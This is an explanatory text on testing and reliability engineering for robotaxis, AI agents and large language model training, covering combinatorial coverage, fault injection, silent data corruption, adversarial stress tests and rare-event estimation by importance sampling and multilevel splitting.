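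Suppose the detector misses pedestrians only when four conditions coincide: dusk, a wet road, oncoming headlights and dark clothing. Each test contains 210 groups of four values, so 112 tests contain at most 23,520 of the 53,760 possible groups. An array that covers every triple therefore leaves out at least 56 per cent of the groups of four, and the combination that causes the misses may be among them. The 24 tests that cover every pair leave out at least 90 per cent. Covering every group of four requires 508 tests, which would take one night in a simulator at a minute per test, but about three months of working days on a track at an hour per test.

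Experience with ordinary software suggests that most failures depend on only a few conditions. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, in LogiGear Magazine, reports that about 40 per cent of failures in a web server came from a single value, such as a file name that was too long, and almost 90 per cent from three values or fewer. It also reports that in the systems NIST examined, starting in 1999, combinations of at most four to six values were enough to trigger every failure.

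Those failures came from code with explicit conditions written by a programmer, and few decisions in code depend on seven conditions at once. A pedestrian detector has no such conditions, and its output depends on thousands of pixels together, so the same limit may not apply.

A learned component may also fail only some of the time under the same listed conditions. If a detector misses a tenth of pedestrians under one combination of conditions, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single test of that combination. Thirty tests with different pedestrians and backgrounds have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one miss. Running each of the 112 tests 30 times takes 3,360 runs, still far fewer than a million.

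The choice of values matters as much as the choice of factors. The detector in the earlier example worked at 10 and 1,000 lux but failed at 100. If the four values for light are 10, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 lux, even testing all 1,048,576 combinations would miss the failure. Some combinations are also impossible, such as snow at 35°C. Deleting a test that contains an impossible combination may remove the only test of some other pair, so the tester has to exclude impossible combinations when building the array.

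A covering array includes rare and common conditions about equally often. The failure rate in use depends on how often each condition occurs, so the share of the array's tests that fail does not estimate it.

Teams can apply the same counting to data they already have. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe how Lanus and colleagues measure which combinations of values appear in a dataset, and which appear in one dataset but not in another. A team might find that its road recordings contain 700 of the 720 pairs but its training images only 650. Pairs that appear in the recordings but not in the training images are obvious candidates for the next tests. The comparison's accuracy depends on the data's labels, since someone has to record that an image shows a wet road.

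### Scenarios

A list of conditions describes a single moment, but many failures depend on the order and timing of events. In the failure behind one of Waymo's recalls, the car moved off after losing sight of a police officer. A test with the officer in plain view would have covered the condition "officer present" but missed this failure.

Scenario coverage starts from a catalogue of event sequences, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van while the car approaches". It measures what share of these sequences the tests have run and how much of the range of speeds, distances and timings they have covered within each. For an AI agent that handles bookings, the catalogue might include a customer who confirms a change and then withdraws it before the agent has finished.

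A team can run every scenario once, report full coverage, and still have very little evidence that the system works. For example, a car at 25 mph that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 15 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, even a slow detector will pass, and at 5 metres no car could stop in time. The useful runs are those near 15 metres, where a small delay in detection determines whether the car hits the pedestrian. The team should therefore record the distances and speeds it tested as well as the name of the scenario.

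Simulated people are another weakness. If a scripted pedestrian walks at a constant speed whatever the car does, the tests will not show what happens when a pedestrian sees the car, hesitates and steps back. Recordings from the road include such behaviour, but they contain few dangerous encounters.

### Results by subgroup

After testing, the team can break the results down by subgroup, such as a pedestrian's age, the time of day or the language of a customer's request. This can reveal a failure that the average hides, if each group has enough tests and its own requirement.

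Breaking results down by one attribute at a time can still hide a failure. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are children and 200 appear at night, including 10 of the children. The detector finds all 90 children in daylight but only 2 of the 10 at night, and 188 of the 190 adults at night. It scores 92 per cent for children and 95 per cent at night, even though it misses eight of the ten children at night.

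Breaking the results down further makes the groups smaller. A detector that misses one person in ten has a 12 per cent chance of finding all 20 people in a group of 20, so a perfect score there is weak evidence. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If each of 40 groups has a 5 per cent chance of looking bad by luck, about two will. The team can treat a poor result as a reason to collect new data from that group, and base its conclusion on the new data.

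### Judging outputs without a reference answer

All these tests need a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. For a payroll program, a tester can work out the correct pay from the tax rules. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the lack of a reliable oracle an overarching problem in testing systems with learned components. People have to label camera images by hand, which is slow, and a question to a language model may have many acceptable answers. A simulator stores the position of each pedestrian it places, so it can label simulated images automatically, but the tester then has to consider how well those images match real ones.

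In differential testing, testers give the same input to several systems that do the same job and investigate any disagreement. Pei and colleagues compared several models that steer a car. A tool called CRADLE compared three neural network libraries using 30 models and found several bugs and more than 100 inconsistencies. The method detects a fault only if at least one system gives a different answer, which is a serious limitation for learned models because they often make the same mistakes.

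Metamorphic testing needs only one system and can find errors without labelled data. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the system on both versions and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. For example, a pedestrian should still be detected when the image is slightly darkened. Suppose a detector marks 2,400 pedestrians in a collection of unlabelled photographs, but fails to mark 48 of them again after the tester darkens every photograph by a tenth. Each of those 48 cases, 2 per cent of the original detections, involves at least one error, because either the detector has now missed a real person or its original detection was false.

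The method works only if the relation is true. If the tester darkens a photograph by 95 per cent, even a person might not see the pedestrian, so a missed detection doesn't prove that the system is faulty. Darkening an image also differs from photographing the same street at dusk, when headlights and reflections change too. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that good relations require detailed knowledge of the system and its use. They cite a study that combined metamorphic testing with random inputs and found critical errors in a driving system's obstacle detection.

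Some useful relations require the output to stay the same, while others require it to change or limit how it can change. An airline's agent should give the same refund whatever the customer's name, but a different answer when "refundable" becomes "non-refundable" in the ticket. If longer notice never reduces a refund under the airline's rules, cancelling a week earlier should not produce a smaller one. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester also needs a baseline. If the agent contradicts itself on 3 per cent of repeated, identical questions and on 5 per cent of reworded ones, only about two percentage points are evidence that wording matters. The other three points are also a problem, but they reflect run-to-run variation.

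Metamorphic tests do not catch mistakes that a system makes consistently. A detector that misses the same wheelchair user in the original and the darkened photograph satisfies the relation, and so does one that never detects anybody. Metamorphic tests can add many checks to a smaller set of labelled tests with little extra work, but they cannot replace it.

### Factors missing from the list

To measure coverage, someone lists conditions, scenarios or subgroups and calculates the share that the tests include. The calculation leaves out any factor missing from the list, so failing to test that factor cannot lower the score.

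Suppose the robotaxi team has covered all 720 pairs of values from its ten factors, but ran every test on roads without standing water. After a car drives into a flood, the team adds water depth as an eleventh factor with four values, which raises the number of pairs to 880. The old tests cover the original 720 and another 40 that combine "no water" with the values of the other factors, so coverage falls from 100 to 86 per cent. The other 120 pairs were already untested when the team reported full coverage.

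Test results can sometimes point to a missing factor. If the same row of a covering array fails in 12 of 30 runs, the team can look for something those 12 runs share that the array's ten factors do not describe, such as the colour of the pavement or a smear on the lens. This works only if the missing factor varied during the tests. If no run had standing water on the road, water depth cannot explain why some runs failed and others passed, and the team cannot tell from the results whether it matters.

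## Injecting faults and applying stress

Covering arrays mostly vary conditions outside the system, and the tests usually run with every component working properly. A robotaxi that handles rain at night may still fail if its camera freezes for a second, and a month of ordinary testing may never include a frozen camera. In fault injection, testers cause the fault themselves and observe whether the rest of the system can handle it. Many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live service, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains for messages between AI agents.

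### Running an injection test

Testers first choose a fault model (what goes wrong and how often), where and when to inject the fault, and a workload (the task the system performs during the test). For the robotaxi, the fault might be that the camera repeats its last image for one second. The testers inject it between the camera and the detector, just as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The workload is a drive at 25 mph, so the car travels about 11 metres while the image is frozen.

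The effect of freezing a car's camera image can depend on where the car is and which time stamp the injector puts on the image. On an empty road, the freeze does no harm. If the injector repeats the old time stamp along with the old image, the software can detect that the image is out of date and stop the car. But some real faults put a new time stamp on an old image, and that check would miss them.

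Testers run the workload with and without the fault, keep everything else the same, and compare the two runs. The fault is masked if the system still does what it should, and detected if the system raises an alarm or moves to a safe state. Otherwise the result is a silent failure.

Suppose testers freeze a car's camera in 1,000 runs, and 700 of the faults are masked, 250 are detected and 50 cause silent failures. The car avoided silent failure in 95 per cent of runs, but the 700 masked faults would have caused no failure even without an alarm. If all 250 detected freezes would otherwise have caused a failure, the car caught 250 of the 300 harmful freezes, or 83 per cent. Adding 4,000 runs on empty roads, where the freezes are masked, would raise the first figure to 99 per cent but leave the second unchanged. Testers also have to check what happened after each alarm, because a car can detect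 a frozen camera and still brake too late.

The run without the fault is the control. Learned systems sometimes fail without an injected fault, and their results vary, so testers need several clean runs to estimate how large a difference to expect by chance. The injector itself can also disturb the system. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an injector that sits between an agent and its tools, which communicate through a standard called MCP. It reads each tool call, uses a random draw to determine whether to apply a fault, forwards the call, alters the reply if necessary and logs what it did. One setting passes every reply through unchanged, so testers can check whether the injector alone affects the agent. A fixed random seed lets them repeat the same schedule of faults.

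### One flipped bit

At the lowest level, a stray particle or a defective circuit can turn a stored 0 into a 1. Computers commonly store a number in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction:

value = ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

A model weight of 0.5 has a fraction of zero and an exponent of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by only about 6 × 10^−8.

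The effect of a flip also depends on the starting value. A weight of 4 has a 1 as its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit shrinks the weight to about 1.2 × 10^−38, which is practically zero. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that also has eight exponent bits. Counting the exponent bits from 0, flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. Gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust each weight during training, are often tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0 and a flip enlarges them. Xia and colleagues therefore scale the gradients up, so that a flip is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it.

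Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested which bit flips affect training. They trained a language model with 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps and corrupted about one step in ten. In separate runs, they flipped each of the 32 bits in a register that held two bfloat16 numbers. Four positions raised the model's final error beyond its normal variation, and six produced not-a-number (NaN) values. All ten were exponent bits. The other 22 had no noticeable effect, so a tester who picked a bit at random would have seen no effect about two-thirds of the time.

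### Silent corruption in large-model training and use

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong number without any error signal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two field reports. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs, so that is about one interruption per 394 years of running a single GPU. The true rate of corruption is probably higher, because Meta's count includes only events that stopped the training and that engineers traced to their cause.

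Ma and colleagues studied real faults rather than simulated ones. They used 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. Healthy servers always gave exactly the same results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. The worst server got about 2.9 per cent of the values wrong in one part of the calculation, while three servers made no errors in any of the four parts the researchers compared.

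When the researchers trained new models, the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was nearly the same on every server, but the weights on the faulty servers drifted away from those on the healthy servers. They also fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained on healthy servers, and the differences were no larger than reordering the training data would cause. But on one faulty server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got no questions right on a task where the healthy model scored 90.8 per cent.

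Measuring the corruption also changed how often it happened. One server produced wrong gradients at every step when the researchers compared the servers once per step. When they compared the output of every module, the chips spent more time waiting and the same server rarely made an error.

Fifteen servers are too few for a systematic comparison of faults. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. It reproduced these patterns during 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models, with one defective GPU among 16. The defect corrupted anywhere from one training step in a thousand to every step.

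Between 57 and 76 per cent of the runs, depending on the model and number format, ended with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 1 per cent of a clean run's. Defects that were active in 1 per cent of steps or fewer made no measurable difference to perplexity. In one 16-bit format with the defect active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, against 28.54 for a clean run, but one run in twenty reached at least 192. The results apply only to defects that the hardware does not mask, correct or report, because the team excluded the rest.

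For the smaller model, the number format affected how runs failed as well as how often.

| Number format | Perplexity unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

A run that finishes with a damaged model is worse than a crash, because engineers can see a crash and restart from a saved copy, while a damaged model may go into service. By that standard FP8 was the safest of the three formats, although FP16 crashed least. However, even a model with normal perplexity could do worse on other language tests.

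The studies disagree about where faults do the most harm. Altenbernd and colleagues trained on a single GPU and found that almost all the lasting increase in error came from the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients of the weights did little damage, partly because training averaged them with the gradients from 15 healthy GPUs. Xia and colleagues found lasting damage from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which other words a model attends to. These errors barely changed the loss at first, while errors in several other places caused large jumps that faded. The experiments differed in how many GPUs they used and how they modeled faults, and none trained a model with more than 1.3 billion parameters, so a team with a much larger system should not copy any one ranking of weak points.

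When a language model is in use, the effect of a fault depends on the stage at which it occurs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes an injector that can flip a bit while the model processes the prompt, generates its first token or generates a later one. An error during prompt processing can corrupt the stored context that all later tokens depend on, whereas an error in the first token directly changes how the answer starts. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, a group led by Sun found that random bit flips degraded language models' answers more than researchers had assumed, and that larger models were no more resilient. Tyagi and colleagues report that the group's experiment had more than 13 million runs.

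### Sensors, data and memory

Sensor faults often vary in severity, so testers can increase them gradually. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to one side, so the car can mistake someone on the pavement for someone in the road, or the reverse. The image still looks normal. A team can test rotations of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 degree to find out how large an error the car tolerates and whether its calibration check raises an alarm before that point.

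Corrupted data can be equally plausible. For example, testers can give an airline's agent a table in which some fares are in pounds but carry a dollar sign. They can also damage a copy of the training data, for instance by deleting the bounding boxes around 1 per cent of cyclists, and see whether the data checks detect it. To measure the effect on the model, they have to train several models on the clean data and several on the damaged data, because even models trained on the same data differ.

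Suppose that yesterday the airline moved its deadline for free flight changes from 24 to 48 hours before departure. Testers restore the old note about the 24-hour deadline to the agent's memory and ask about changing a flight that leaves in 30 hours. If the agent looks up the current rule and answers correctly, it has masked the fault. If it reports the conflict and asks a person, it has detected the fault. If it promises a free change, it has failed silently. For agents with lasting memory, Pan and colleagues also recommend testing whether deletion works and whether the agent can recover its earlier state.

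### Faults in an agent's tools and model calls

In a multi-agent system, testers can inject faults into model calls, tool calls, and the sending or receipt of messages. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that does this and marks the affected step in the log, so engineers can tell an injected fault from a natural one.

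Agents cope much better with a tool that openly fails than with one that returns bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered tool responses in twelve ways and gave five agent configurations a score out of ten on each. The average was about 9.2 for the four faults in tool execution and about 4.8 for the four in data quality. An agent that gets an error message can try again, but it has no reason to when an otherwise normal reply contains a wrong value.

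Tan and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the model's replies instead. Their tool, AgentChaos, intercepts the replies at the HTTP layer, the part of the software that exchanges messages with the model over the network, so testers do not have to change the agent's code. Its six basic faults are a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30 per cent of its length, garbled characters and a reply in the wrong format. Testers can apply each fault once, on every call, on 30 per cent of calls or on the first three calls. With some compound faults and faults at fixed positions, there are 65 configurations in total.

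The project measured how much the faults reduced the share of tasks that each agent system solved on its first attempt. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Agent system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Seed 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (fixed pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
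| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

Pan and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that reliability depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. The table supports this, since MapCoder lost at least 24 points more than any other system with every model, while changing the model within a system made a difference of at most 6.5 points. A likely reason is that MapCoder passes a plan from one stage to the next, so a damaged plan leads to damaged code, whereas a system that revises its work has more chances to recover.

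The systems' order of robustness varies with the model in the table on the project's page, although the page also claims that the order is the same for all four models. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. Part of the difference between systems may also arise because a system that makes more model calls receives more faults under some of the schedules.

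The most harmful fault was a reply cut short. Software usually detects a server error or timeout and tries again, but it may accept half a plan as complete. Existing diagnostic methods identified this fault in only 4.3 per cent of cases. The project's documentation, also titled *AgentChaos*, describes garbled and wrongly formatted replies as the most dangerous in practice, but in the project's own results garbled characters did less damage than any other basic fault.

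### Choosing among combinations of faults

A list of 200 faults contains 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. At one minute per run, testing the single faults takes about three hours, the pairs two weeks and the triples two and a half years. Running each combination several times, or injecting each fault at several possible times, multiplies these figures.

Random selection often misses harmful combinations when they are rare. If 20 of the 19,900 pairs cause a failure, 500 randomly chosen pairs have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one harmful pair. The team can start with combinations from its fault tree, but software can also use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. FATE, which Gunawi and colleagues built in 2011 to test cloud storage, prioritises combinations that trigger recovery behaviour it has not yet observed. If two faults lead to the same retry in the same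 part of the program, FATE can postpone many of the near-duplicate combinations that involve them.

Lineage-driven fault injection, which Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein introduced in 2015, starts from a successful run and works backwards to find faults that could have made it fail. Suppose an airline records a refund when the payment service replies, and a nightly comparison of accounts adds any refund whose reply was lost. Either route is enough to record the refund, so losing the reply or the comparison alone cannot lose the record. The tool therefore injects both faults together and skips pairs that leave either route intact. If the refund is still recorded, there must be a third route, which the tool adds to its analysis.

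This requires knowing which earlier events an outcome depended on. Ordinary software can log that a record came from a particular message, but a language model's answer may depend on anything in its prompt, and the log does not show which sentence affected the answer. The method can still choose faults for the software around a model, but it gives little basis for ruling out combinations of faults whose effects pass through the model.

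### Faults missing from the fault model

An injection campaign can give a misleading result if real faults differ from the injected ones. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of protecting language models in use, injects only brief calculation errors. It leaves out permanent defects because they are relatively easy to detect, and memory faults because error-correcting codes handle them. Such limits make an experiment manageable, but these reasons do not always hold. Ma and colleagues report that some of their faulty servers began to fail only after use in training, so a defect could corrupt a long run before the next hardware test. Altenbernd and colleagues note that the usual codes may miss an error of three or more flipped bits.

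Tyagi and colleagues show that testing with only brief faults would miss some of the harm that recurring defects cause. A single fault can make the loss jump, after which training recovers. A recurring defect can also stall training, leave the model worse without triggering an alarm, or slowly shift its weights while the loss looks normal. A team that injected one bit flip at a time would find that training recovers, but would be wrong to assume the same about a defective chip. Real defects can also corrupt a whole block or row of numbers at once, which isolated random flips do not imitate.

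Tyagi and colleagues assumed that only one defect is active during a run. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes an injector that can introduce several faults in the same run, which is necessary for testing how they interact.

A short fault list can make an agent look much better than it is. A team that tested the five agents in *AgentCheck* only with tools that fail openly would report a pass rate of about 92 per cent. Adding an equal number of data-quality faults would lower it to about 70 per cent. A list of standard network faults would probably have omitted the misrouted requests and the compiler fault that degraded Claude in 2025. Teams can add faults to the list as they occur in service, but only after those faults have reached users.

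### Three kinds of accelerated test

Even with a good fault list, most runs under ordinary conditions end without a failure. Accelerated tests make failures more frequent. Hong and colleagues include test planning in SMART, a statistical framework for AI reliability, and Pan and colleagues take three kinds of acceleration from it.

A team can put more requests through the system in testing than it would receive in normal use. An agent that serves 1,000 customers a day can handle 100,000 simulated requests, or a hundred days' work, in one day of testing. The result applies to normal use if the requests are realistic and the failures don't depend on elapsed time. Faster use does not reproduce failures caused by a password that expires after 90 days or a note that becomes outdated over a month.

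A team can also make the input data harder, for instance with errors, deliberate attacks or an unusual mix of categories. Or it can make the environment harsher, such as with heavy rain for a car or failing tools for an agent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does both. It gives agents tasks with up to two levels of rewording and other disturbances, and runs each version with and without tool faults. This can show whether an agent that copes with each problem separately fails when they occur together.

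Pan and colleagues summarise a laboratory test of harder inputs by Faddi and colleagues (2025). That group trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and attacked it with altered images. One attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the classifier's error, and changes them all accordingly:

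altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image).

The strength ε (epsilon) limits how much each pixel can change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, a pixel can change by at most about 8 of the usual 256 brightness levels, which a person may hardly notice. The other attack, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change within the same limit.

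The group set the noise levels in advance, counted misclassifications and retrained the classifier on the attacks. It then fitted a software reliability growth model, which describes how failures accumulate as testing and repair continue. The model fit the failure counts better when it included the strength and mix of the attacks and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered as the classifier adapted. The method gives engineers a record of how the classifier's robustness changed over rounds of retraining, which a single accuracy score would not. The counts apply only to the chosen attacks and strengths.

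### From stress to normal use

For a physical part, an engineer can often convert a failure rate under stress into one for normal use. When a chemical reaction wears out a part, the usual law for the effect of heat is

acceleration factor = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)],

where E is the activation energy, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10^−5 electronvolts per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, this gives the factor of 133 in NIST's example. A part that fails on average once in 1,000 hours at 125°C should therefore fail about once in 133,000 hours at 25°C, provided that the same reaction causes the failure at both temperatures.

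Learned components seldom follow such a law. Suppose classifier A errs on 4 per cent of ordinary images and 60 per cent of attacked ones, while classifier B errs on 6 and 30 per cent. The attack multiplies A's error rate by 15 and B's by 5. A tester who divided B's error rate on attacked images by A's factor would predict an ordinary error rate of 2 per cent, a third of the true rate, and would choose B although it makes more mistakes in normal use. The attack creates different mistakes instead of speeding up the ones that ordinary images cause. Retraining can change the factor again.

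A team can convert a failure rate measured under an injected fault into an overall failure rate if it knows how often that fault occurs in service. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls per task and one call in 500 times out, so about 2 per cent of tasks contain a timeout. If the agent fails on 2 per cent of tasks without a timeout and 12 per cent of tasks with one, its overall failure rate is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 12, or 2.2 per cent.

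A high injection rate can spoil this calculation. If testers force one call in five to time out, 62 per cent of tasks will contain at least two timeouts, compared with about one task in 5,500 in service. Most of the measured failures would then come from repeated timeouts within a task, which customers almost never face. The team can instead inject exactly one timeout into each test task, varying the point from task to task, and take the frequency of timeouts from the service's logs.

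## Searching for rare failures and estimating their frequency

After a team has injected every fault on its list, the system may still fail through an unlucky run of ordinary events. The team can search for such failures or estimate how often they happen. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both produce simulated crashes. A search that quickly finds a crash proves that the crash is possible, but it doesn't show how often to expect one, because engineers designed the search to cause crashes.

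*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls the search for individual failures "falsification" and notes that common methods usually cover only some of the ways a system can fail. Fixing every failure such a search finds may therefore lower the failure rate greatly or hardly at all.

An invented example illustrates both tasks. In each run of a simulator, a robotaxi approaches a pedestrian who is about to cross. Low sun washes out the camera image in one run in 1,000, and a van hides the pedestrian until the last moment in one run in 100. The two conditions are independent, and neither causes a collision alone. When both occur, the car hits the pedestrian half the time. The failure rate is therefore 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5, or five failures per million runs.

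With random runs, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed. An error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in 200,000 runs on average, observing that many takes 20 million runs, or 231 days on one computer at one second per run.

### Searching for the most probable failure

In driving, a collision is almost always possible because an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment. A search for any collision will therefore return many that no car could avoid and that hardly ever happen. Adaptive stress testing (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

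A learning program controls the random events in the simulator, such as wind or the actions of other drivers, while the system under test responds as usual. The program receives a large reward if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise, it receives a penalty based on the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure. At each step before the end, the program also receives the logarithm of the chosen event's probability, so less likely events lower its total reward more.

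Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most probable one scores highest. In the robotaxi example, the glare, the van and the late reaction contribute −6.9, −4.6 and −0.7, for a total of −12.2. If a collision depended on a one-in-a-billion action by the pedestrian, that action alone would contribute −20.7, so the collision would rank lower. The miss distance helps at the start, before the program has caused any failures, by distinguishing near misses from uneventful runs.

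Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X was due to replace TCAS, which large airliners already carried. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

ACAS X was compiled software whose internal state could not be observed, and the simulator had too many parts to control one by one. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the search therefore supplied seeds for the simulator's random number generators. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the search could return to a promising moment by replaying them and try a different continuation. It spent most of its runs on continuations that had scored well, but gave a bonus to those it had seldom tried.

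The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds one pilot took to respond, so he started climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, conflicting messages led the system to give all three pilots the same climb rate, which left them no further apart vertically. The developers already knew about this weakness and were working on it.

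The 18 per cent is the search's success rate and does not directly measure the risk of collision. For that risk, Lee and colleagues cite separate simulations of about 75 million encounters, in which near-collisions occurred in 3.6 of every 10,000 encounters with ACAS X and 4.4 with TCAS. In another set of 100,000 encounters, the figures were 187 and 411. The rate therefore also depends on which encounters the testers simulate. The search found no near-collision in 82 two-aircraft encounters, but this does not prove safety, because it may have missed one.

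A variation of the method compares two systems by running them in parallel with the same seeds and rewarding failures that occur in only one. From 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 near-collisions that occurred only under ACAS X and 39 that occurred only under TCAS. The 28 came from only ten starting encounters, so several may be versions of the same failure. Engineers can use this kind of search to compare a retrained model with the version it replaces.

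### Importance sampling

Testers can estimate the frequency of a failure with importance sampling, which means making the failure's rare conditions common in testing and then correcting the result. In the robotaxi example, this takes three steps.

1. The testers raise the probability of glare and of the van to one half each. Both then occur in a quarter of the runs, and an eighth of all runs end in a collision.
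2. They give each collision a weight, which is the probability of its conditions in service divided by their probability in the test. The weight is (0.001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.01 ÷ 0.5), or 0.00004.
3. They add up the weights of the collisions and divide by the total number of runs.

In 700 runs, they should see about 88 collisions, which gives 88 × 0.00004 ÷ 700, or 5.03 in a million. If a share r of the runs fails and all failures have the same weight, the relative error after n runs is

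√((1 − r) ÷ (r × n)).

When r is one eighth, the error is √(7 ÷ n), so 700 runs reduce it to 10 per cent. Random testing needs almost 29,000 times as many runs for the same error.

The failures in the robotaxi example all have the same weight, which is unusual. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of importance sampling into one part that comes from how rarely the test runs fail and another that comes from how unevenly the failures are weighted. The second part is zero in the robotaxi example but can dominate in a long simulation, where the weight is a product of many ratios.

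Traffic simulations have this problem because every surrounding car makes a random choice at every moment. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves and removed uneventful moments from the training data so that learning concentrated on the critical ones. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation.

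### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires testers to decide which probabilities to change. Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies runs that have already moved some way towards a failure. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces multilevel splitting to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the procedure for communication networks. Engineers choose a measure of progress towards failure and divide it into levels. When a run reaches a new level, the simulator saves its complete state. The engineers then start new runs from the saved states, with fresh random events, and record what fraction reach the next level. They multiply the fractions from all the stages to estimate the failure rate.

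In the robotaxi example, suppose the glare comes before the van. Of 300,000 runs, about 300 reach the glare. The testers restart from those 300 states to make 30,000 new runs, and the van hides the pedestrian in about 300 of them. They continue 300 runs from there, and about 150 end in a collision. The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5, as before. If the restarted runs behave independently, about 330,000 runs give a relative error of 10 per cent.

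That is 60 times fewer than random testing needs, though far more than 700. Most of the runs are spent on the first stage, because only one in 1,000 passes it. If the glare builds up gradually and the van hides the pedestrian bit by bit, the testers can set five levels so that a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next level. Runs that continue from the fifth level then have a one-in-two chance of ending in a collision. About 4,600 runs are enough for each of these six stages, or 28,000 in total.

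*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the choice of levels strongly affects how much computation the method needs. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes an adaptive version that sets the levels during the test, typically by keeping a fixed fraction of the runs, those that have progressed furthest. This version still depends on how progress is measured. If the measure tracks only glare and hidden pedestrians, the method will abandon a run that was heading for a collision of another kind.

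### A third condition that nobody listed

The example so far assumes that the engineers know every cause of failure. Now suppose there is one they haven't listed. In one run in 100,000, the car's clock jumps, the planner treats an old image as current, and the car always hits the pedestrian. This adds ten failures per million runs to the five they know about, so the true rate is three times their estimate.

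The 700 weighted runs have only a 0.7 per cent chance of including a clock jump. Otherwise, the testers see about 88 collisions with equal weights and report five in a million with an error of 10 per cent. They calculate that error only from the variation among the failures they observed, so it doesn't account for the clock jumps they missed. Yang and colleagues point out that their own method has the same problem, because the observed weights can look even while a path to failure that the samples missed makes the true error arbitrarily large.

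A clock jump that did appear in the test could be just as misleading. If neither glare nor a van was present, the run would have a weight of about 4, because those ordinary conditions are less common in the test than in service. The single collision from that run would raise the estimate to about 5,700 in a million, more than 370 times the true rate. The low and high estimates would average out to the true rate if the test were repeated endlessly, but a team runs it only once.

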